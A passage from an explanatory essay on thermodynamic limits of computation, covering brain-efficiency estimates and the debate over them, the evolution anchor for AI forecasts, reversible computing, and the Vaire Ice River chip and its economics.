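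His preferred estimate is far lower, at roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. It comes from counting the signals that cross synapses (the junctions between neurons) and the FLOPs needed to model them. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹ below 10 percent. The limit method's figure is about seven million times 10¹⁵, so it rules out only extreme views, such as the view that a machine would have to simulate the brain's chemistry in great detail. At 20 watts, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, about 2.6 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's Rubin at FP4 and five times its efficiency at FP8.

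### A billion years of sunlight

Wolpert (2016) discussed how the flow of sunlight limits the rate at which life on Earth can process information. Ege Erdil (2022), in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, quantified that idea for AI forecasters while examining Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines. That report's most conservative estimate assumes that training a transformative AI would take as much computation as all nervous systems have done since the first neurons, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

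Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out Erdil's steps. Earth takes in about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of empty space, that would allow about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then makes four deductions:

- two orders of magnitude because Earth's surface is at about 300 K
- two or three because a FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 erasures
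- four or five because real systems don't operate at the limit
- two or three because most of the energy plays no part in evolution

This leaves about 10³⁶ FLOP a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years. At 300 K, the Landauer limit would allow about 10⁵⁴ erasures from a billion years of sunlight. The nine orders of magnitude between that figure and the FLOP estimate come from rough guesses about biology and computing.

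Ahuja and Schmidt object that living things convert energy into computation far less efficiently than the limit allows. They replace the limit with the efficiency of a human being, reasoning that an average joule of sunlight surely produces less computation than a joule used by a person. Their upper bounds are 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the brain's energy consumption and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using the whole body's. The change in efficiency alone can't explain such low figures, because at 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J, a billion years of sunlight would yield 2 × 10⁴⁷ FLOP, which is more than Erdil's total. Their bounds must include another very large reduction, probably for sunlight that living things never use.

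Erdil himself worried that Earth's history may greatly understate the computation needed to evolve intelligence. If evolution has run on many planets and produced intelligence on only a few, only those few have anyone to make the estimate. In response, he cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson, which suggests that the step from apes to humans happened too quickly to have been one of evolution's improbable ones. Ahuja and Schmidt add that simulating the environment in which animals evolved could take more energy than the real environment used. Even without these complications, 10⁴⁵ FLOP is about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the computation used to train GPT-4, so the bound constrains forecasts very little.

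### Is the brain close to the limit?

Carlsmith's and Erdil's bounds hold even if brains are far from the limit. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell makes the stronger claim that the brain is probably within about an order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size. His estimate covers computing in the synapses and signalling between them.

A synapse in effect multiplies an incoming signal by a stored weight. Cannell assumes that larger synapses do this in analog with about 8 bits of precision, so they have to distinguish 256 levels. Random variation in a stream of N charged particles grows with the square root of N, so this takes around 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell uses 100,000, at about 0.1 electronvolts (eV) each. One eV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, or about 39 kT at room temperature. On these figures, the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

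Cannell treats a nerve fibre or a metal wire as a chain of elements about a nanometre long, each using 0.1 to 1 eV to pass on a bit. At the higher figure, a million kilometres of nerve fibre carrying 10 bits per second would use about a watt. He puts the brain's total power at around 10 watts, which leaves little room for improvement.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, put the brain's energy use about six orders of magnitude above the limit. According to Cannell, Yudkowsky based his figure of half a million on the thousands of ions that cross the membrane along each stretch of nerve fibre and have to be pumped back. Carlsmith's preferred estimate gives a similar answer. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it uses about 700,000 times the minimum energy at 10 erasures per FLOP, and about 50,000 times the minimum at 140.

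The LessWrong user DaemonicSigil replied to Cannell in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023). DaemonicSigil first objects to Cannell's multiplying the Landauer limit by about 50 because a reliable bit needs around 1 eV. DaemonicSigil accepts that the bit must hold this energy, but points out that erasing it need not turn all the energy into heat. Cannell answered that every conventional computer does turn all of it into heat, and that kT ln 2 applies only with nearly infinite time and a useless error rate of 50 percent. He is right about conventional computers and time, but wrong about errors, because the feedback-trap experiment of Jun and colleagues approached the limit without a single failed erasure.

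DaemonicSigil then argues that nothing in physics requires multiplication to be analog. A digital multiplication that discards its two 8-bit inputs loses 16 bits, which takes at least 0.3 eV, compared with roughly 6,000 eV in Cannell's analog estimate. Ordinary logic gates would lose about 140 bits, or 2.5 eV, which is still far below Cannell's figure. Cannell replies that this ignores the energy needed for reliable switching and for the wires inside any practical multiplier.

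### Does sending a bit further take more energy?

The most important disagreement is about the energy needed to move bits along wires. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for moving it. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which can carry its data any distance without using energy. Whoever stops the drive can recover the energy that set it moving.

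Cannell accepts that optical and superconducting signals can escape his bound. But he argues that light's wavelength, about a thousand times an electron's, makes optical parts too bulky to replace the short wires that dominate a chip, and that superconductors will be impractical for the foreseeable future. DaemonicSigil replies that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that these are engineering obstacles that future inventors might overcome. Cannell concedes that he should have said "limits for conventional computation".

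Even for ordinary metal wires, thermodynamics doesn't set a minimum energy per nanometre. Cannell's model predicts about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre at 1 volt. He takes the close match with real wires as evidence for the model, but ordinary circuit theory predicts the same number. Ho and colleagues use a capacitance of about 0.2 picofarads per millimetre for today's wires, and changing the voltage of a millimetre of such wire by 1 volt turns 100 femtojoules into heat. The two models differ at lower voltages. At 0.1 volts, circuit theory predicts 1 femtojoule per millimetre and Cannell's model predicts about 10.

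Thermal noise doesn't rule out going lower still. On a wire one millimetre long, the noise is about 0.14 millivolts, so a 10-millivolt signal would be clear. Sending it would take about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 0.0024 kT per nanometre, nearly 300 times less than erasing a bit at every nanometre. Present transistors can't work at 10 millivolts, so the receiving end would need an amplifier, whose energy use wouldn't grow with the length of the wire.

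Nerve fibres use energy along their whole length because they renew the signal as it travels. Frank told Open Philanthropy that engineers can send signals with very little loss by relying on inertia, while the brain relies on diffusion, which can't exploit inertia. Cannell's estimate may therefore be fair for the energy that a brain made of nerve fibres needs, but other machines wouldn't necessarily need as much.

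*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) offered money for a serious review of Cannell's technical claims, and another reader promised to match it. The organiser found DaemonicSigil's reply unconvincing because it relied on exotic reversible computers. In the discussion, one commenter asked how the brain could be near any limit when about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules carry each signal across a synapse. Cannell answered that a synapse also stores and updates its weight, and that analog precision requires many particles. The commenter replied that this still didn't explain why so many were necessary.

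In June 2023, the contest also led to a separate post about energy losses in chip wires, and the organiser announced the awards in July. Entries could win by deepening the debate even if they were wrong, so the awards could not show which side was right.

### From the brain's efficiency to AI risk

The brain's efficiency matters to Cannell because it affects how much hardware could still improve after AI matches the brain. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, he reasons, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two more decades, and AI systems that design better hardware could achieve those gains much faster. If the brain is near the limits, AI will already have used up most of the possible gains by the time it catches up.

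Cannell's premise concerns conventional hardware, which still has some room to surpass the brain's efficiency. The ceilings of Ho and colleagues are about 94 times the brain's 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/J at FP4 and 24 times at FP8. These ratios are very uncertain, because Carlsmith's range for the brain spans four orders of magnitude and the ceilings leave out the energy for fetching data from memory. They are still far smaller than a millionfold gain, so Cannell may well be right about conventional hardware.

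That isn't enough to support the conclusion about risk, because an AI doesn't have to run on 20 watts. One commenter on the prize announcement noted that even a machine using a thousand times the brain's power would cost less in electricity than the local minimum wage. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 20 kilowatts costs $2 an hour. Cannell replied that the world produced less than 5 terawatts, enough for only 250 million such machines, and that the supply of GPUs was a much tighter constraint. Other critics answered that an AI developer could make more chips, or that AI systems could design better ones.

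Cannell was mainly arguing against a scenario in which an AI rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable on the hardware it already has. The Landauer limit has little bearing on that scenario, since better software can do the same task with fewer operations. Cannell argues separately that the brain's software is also efficient, an argument he calls "softer and less quantitative". He expects the greatest advantage of digital minds to be their speed, which they can gain by using more power.

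## Reversible computing and whether it can pass the limit

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, and nobody knows of a minimum energy for a step that a machine can undo. A reversible computer, which takes only such steps, could in principle exceed both Forethought's and Epoch's ceilings. Forethought mentions that reversible computing "could go further still".

### Gates that keep their inputs

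In a reversible computation, according to IEEE's *Reversible Computing*, every output state comes from exactly one input state. An AND gate fails this test. A reversible gate needs as many outputs as inputs. The Toffoli gate, a standard example, has three of each. It passes A and B through unchanged and flips C only if A and B are both 1:

| Inputs A, B | Outputs if C is 0 | Outputs if C is 1 |
|---|---|---|
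| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

The Toffoli gate's eight possible inputs give eight different outputs, so the inputs can be recovered from the outputs. If the third input, C, starts at 0, the third output is A AND B, and applying a second Toffoli gate to the outputs restores the original three bits. Toffoli gates can carry out any calculation that ordinary gates can. But each AND uses up a fresh 0 and leaves behind A and B, which an ordinary circuit would discard.

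### Running the calculation backwards

Landauer thought reversible operation impractical because of these leftovers. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, he considered a machine that never deleted anything, but dropped the idea when he saw that its records would soon fill its memory. The problem would be far worse today. If a version of NVIDIA's Rubin kept the 30 to 140 bits normally lost in each 8-bit operation, it would fill 65 to 300 petabytes of memory every second.

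In a 1973 paper, *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, Charles Bennett showed how to compute without erasing information. The machine first runs the calculation forwards with reversible gates and keeps all the intermediate results. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing. Finally, it runs the calculation backwards, undoing each step until the memory that held the intermediate results has returned to 0. Only the input and the answer remain, and the cleared memory can be reused.

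If a program takes a trillion operations to turn a few hundred bits of input into a few hundred bits of output, a reversible computer can run it and erase fewer than a thousand bits, when the input and output are discarded at the end. An ordinary chip would erase at least 30 trillion bits running the same program.

Bennett's method takes about twice as many steps as the original calculation and needs enough memory to hold all the intermediate results until the machine starts running backwards. In 1989 he showed how to save memory by taking more steps. The machine divides the calculation into stretches, saves its state after some of them, and clears old saved states by recomputing them from earlier ones and running backwards. In the simplest version, a calculation of 1,024 stretches needs only 11 saved states at a time, but the machine has to run 59,049 stretches, forwards or backwards, compared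 with 2,048 for the 1973 method.

### Charging wires slowly

Reversible gates save little energy if the circuit still turns the energy of its signals into heat. An ordinary chip sets a wire to 1 by connecting it directly to a supply at voltage V. Charging a wire of capacitance C this way turns ½CV² into heat, whatever the resistance, and the ½CV² stored on the wire also becomes heat when it discharges.

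Adiabatic switching avoids most of this loss by raising the supply voltage gradually, so that it stays only slightly ahead of the voltage on the wire. If charging takes a time t, the current is CV/t. A current I through a resistance R gives off heat at the rate I²R, so the energy lost is

(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t) × CV²

This holds when t is much longer than RC, roughly the time the wire takes to charge when connected abruptly. At t = 100RC, the loss is 1 percent of CV², a fiftieth of the loss from abrupt charging. The supply can also recover the energy stored on the wire by lowering its voltage just as gradually.

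Reversible logic makes it possible to take the energy back. *Reversible Computing* (Frank, 2021) gives two rules for the circuit: never close a switch that has a voltage across it, and never open one that is carrying a substantial current. To follow the first rule, the supply must match the wire's voltage before reconnecting to it, which is possible only if the circuit still holds information that determines whether the wire is at 0 or 1. A circuit that has erased that information has to discharge the wire abruptly.

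According to the formula, doubling t halves the energy per operation. A chip running at half speed does half as many operations per second, each for half the energy, so its power falls to a quarter. Two such chips do the work of the original on half the power, and ten chips at a tenth of the speed need a tenth of the power. *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis* (von Hippel, 2025) quotes the physicist Hannah Earley as saying that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four. That is true of power, or energy per second, but energy per operation falls only by half. AI suits this approach because many processors can share its calculations.

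This loss has no known minimum because the circuit erases no information, whereas the heat in the bead experiments levelled off near kT ln 2.

### How far below today's chips, and how close to the limit?

Reversible computing saves energy by recovering the energy of signals and by avoiding the heat of erasure. For present chips, only the recovery matters. Frank and Edwards expect a logic signal to take about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules by 2030, which is 70,000 times the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, so avoiding the heat of erasure would save only about 0.001 percent of the signal's energy. Even a chip that recovered 99 percent of that energy would still lose 700 times the limit on each signal. Hänninen, Lu and colleagues (2014) call the heat of erasure "previously insignificant" and expect it to matter in very densely packed devices.

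Leakage makes it hard to get much closer with ordinary transistors, because the longer an operation takes, the more energy leaks through transistors that are switched off. In a simple model, one transistor charges a wire while another, switched off, leaks. If a transistor passes r times as much current when on as when off, the total loss is smallest when the charging time is RC√r, where it equals 2CV²/√r. If r is a million, the best time is 1,000RC and the loss is 250 times smaller than ½CV². With ½CV² at 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, the loss is still about 280 times the Landauer limit. Getting below the limit would require an r of roughly 80 billion.

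Detailed simulations of adiabatic CMOS also show energy losses well above the limit. Frank reports that a simulated shift register, a chain of cells that pass bits along, loses 6.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per transistor in each cycle, which is 2,400 times the limit. The simulated circuit uses decades-old 180-nanometre technology and runs at only a million cycles a second.

Superconducting circuits look better. In simulations, a reversible design from Yokohama National University loses less than kT ln 2 at 4 K while running at around 10 million cycles per second. The group has built chips that confirm the logic works, but the energy figures Frank gives come from simulation. Cooling the circuits also takes energy. Frank allows 1,000 joules of cooling work for each joule of heat, so a circuit that only just reached the limit at 4 K would use 13 times the room-temperature limit overall.

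Physics may allow much lower losses. Frank knows of no general minimum loss for reversible logic, and he argues that the older estimates by Konstantin Likharev and Richard Feynman apply only to particular kinds of device. According to Quanta Magazine, Earley calculated in 2022 that a reversible computer must always give off some heat, but gives off less the more slowly it runs. So a reversible computer can in principle pass the Landauer limit if it runs slowly enough and its parts leak little enough, though nothing yet built in CMOS comes near the limit.

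### Ice River

The most advanced attempt at a commercial reversible chip comes from Vaire Computing, a London company that Earley and the entrepreneur Rodolfo Rosini founded in 2021. Frank joined in 2024, and the company tested its first chip, Ice River, in August 2025.

Ice River is made with an ordinary 22-nanometre CMOS process. It contains an array of capacitors, a shift register, an adder and a resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth. The resonator acts as both clock and power supply, raising and lowering the voltage gradually and recovering part of the energy on each swing. In Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Frank says that no earlier physical chip included both reversible logic and this kind of power supply, and that either one alone recovers little energy.

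Vaire measures its results with a recovery factor, R, which is the energy the logic uses in each cycle divided by the energy lost. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* gives the fraction of energy saved as 1 − 1/R, so an ordinary chip, with a factor of 1, saves nothing. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports factors at 500 MHz of 1.77 for the capacitor array and 1.41 for the adder, which correspond to savings of 44 and 29 percent. The adder's saving matches the figure of around 30 percent that Science News reports.

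Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, which Clarke reported in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* while Vaire was still waiting for the chip. Kahn (2025) reported Vaire's claim that initial tests showed the chip could halve the electricity many computations need, but noted that nobody had independently verified this. The later measurements fell somewhat short.

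Vaire's recovery factor of 1.41 comes from comparing the resonator with a standard driver that switches the voltage abruptly. It shows how much energy the resonator recovers, but not that the adder is more efficient than the best conventional adder. Reversible circuits usually need more parts. In one design that Frank describes, an AND gate takes 14 transistors, compared with 6 in ordinary CMOS. If a reversible adder has to move 41 percent more energy per cycle than a conventional one, a recovery factor of 1.41 saves no energy. Earley told Clarke that Vaire had kept the first chip's logic simple and unoptimised to concentrate on the resonator. The second chip is supposed to compete on performance, power and area.

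eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing* reports that Vaire aims to build an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as energy-efficient as existing ones. Von Hippel describes 4,000 as a theoretical estimate and says that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. A recovery factor of 4,000 would mean losing 0.025 percent of the energy in each cycle, whereas Ice River's adder loses 71 percent. Even a 4,000-fold improvement on a signal of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules would leave it at about 17 times the Landauer limit.

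Vaire does not seem to have published results from a second chip. The latest items on its company page, which run to September 2026, are press coverage and an award for Earley. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept.

### The trouble with the power supply

Other reversible chips worked before Ice River. About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic CMOS test chips, but none has led to a commercial product, according to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026). Erik DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it. But his analysis suggests that Vaire's approach will reach its limit well short of 4,000.

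He lists the usual objections to reversible logic: complicated control, leakage, losses from imperfect switching, extra chip area, lower speed and immature design tools. He thinks the main obstacle has been the inductors, the coils or folded wires that hold the energy while it is outside the logic circuits. A reversible chip moves about as much energy in each clock cycle as the conventional chip it replaces, but saves energy by returning it to the supply. The inductors therefore have to handle nearly the full power of the original chip, and their resistance wastes some of it each cycle.

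DeBenedictis calculates the possible energy saving for a chip of one square centimetre that uses 100 watts at 1 GHz. If copper inductors on the chip were the only source of loss, the saving could be at most about 6-fold with folded wires and 13-fold with spirals. Losses in the logic would reduce both figures. He cites a rule of thumb that a new technology must be ten times better to displace an established one. Before other losses are counted, only the spirals meet that threshold.

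Inductors off the chip can waste less energy, at least at low speeds. Frank's group at Sandia designed a resonator with a simulated quality factor of about 3,000, compared with 6 and 13 for the copper inductors in DeBenedictis's model. A higher quality factor means less energy is lost in each cycle. But the resonator's target frequency was 230 kHz, about 2,000 times lower than Ice River's.

DeBenedictis proposes kinetic inductors instead. These are thin superconducting films that store energy in the motion of their charge carriers, so they have practically no resistance and take up less space than coils. He hasn't built a chip with them, but in his simulation, a power supply using them lost only about a thirtieth of the energy passing through it.

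He expects the idea to become worthwhile first in the chips that control quantum computers. These chips already work at about 4 K, where removing each joule of heat takes at least 70 joules of work. Gradual voltage changes should also disturb the quantum bits less. One existing controller, Horse Ridge, gives off 10 to 165 milliwatts. A single layer of kinetic inductors covering the same area could handle about 425 milliwatts at 1 GHz.

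An AI chip is a much harder case. DeBenedictis estimates that NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds of layers. He suggests stacking them with the methods used to make flash memory, but nobody has done this with inductors. An AI chip at 4 K would also have to save more energy than its refrigerator uses. A 30-fold saving from energy recovery, combined with a roughly 6-fold saving from lowering the voltage from 1 volt to 0.4, comes to about 190-fold. That would offset the energy used by a perfect refrigerator, but not by one that needs Frank's 1,000 joules of work per joule of heat. DeBenedictis also considers superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would need much less cooling.

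### Who would buy twice as many chips?

Frank calls his argument for reversible computing "Running Faster by Running Slower". In his model, the cost of an operation is the cost of the energy it wastes plus the share of the hardware's price that it uses up while it runs. Conventional chips will reach a floor on wasted energy per operation. Frank sees no clear barrier to ever cheaper hardware, so he expects that many slow, efficient reversible chips will eventually beat a few fast conventional ones by an arbitrarily large margin.

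At present prices, however, running reversible chips slowly to save energy would cost more than it saved. Ho and colleagues' figures for 2023 were $30,000 for an H100 and $3,000 for five years of electricity, so hardware made up 91 percent of the total. A hypothetical reversible chip might have the same price, speed and power as an H100, but use half as much energy per operation at half speed. Two of these chips at half speed would do the same work as one at full speed, but would cost $61,500, including $1,500 for electricity, instead of $33,000. The second chip would be worth buying only if it cost less than $1,500, or if electricity cost more than $2 per kilowatt-hour, 20 times the 10 cents assumed here.

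Newer chips use more power, which slightly strengthens the case for reversible computing. At the same 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a Rubin GPU drawing 1,800 to 2,300 watts would use $7,900 to $10,100 of electricity in five years. If it sold for the H100's $30,000, hardware would still be 75 to 79 percent of the total cost, and a higher price would raise that share. Running two at half speed would save money only if the second cost less than about $4,000 to $5,000.

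More generally, in Frank's model, if energy per operation falls in proportion to speed, the total cost is lowest when hardware and energy cost the same. If hardware costs ten times as much as energy, the cheapest choice would be to run the chip about three times faster, provided it could survive ten times the power. Slowing a chip down saves money only when the chip costs less than the electricity it uses over its life.

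A reversible chip that matched a conventional one for speed would avoid this problem, but the savings would still be small compared with the price of the hardware. Cutting an H100's electricity use by 29 percent, the reduction Ice River's adder achieved against its own baseline, would save about $870 over five years. A purchase price just 3 percent higher would cancel that saving. Vaire concedes that its chips need "slightly more silicon area" and have a lower top frequency.

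The calculation changes when power is scarce, because an operator who can't get a bigger grid connection may be willing to pay far more than 10 cents for another kilowatt-hour. Reversible chips running at half speed would each draw a quarter of the power, so a data centre with a fixed supply could run four times as many and do twice as much computing. Each unit of computing would need twice as much hardware, but the only other ways to get the extra computing would be more efficient chips or more power. Frank gives spacecraft as another case where energy is expensive compared with hardware.
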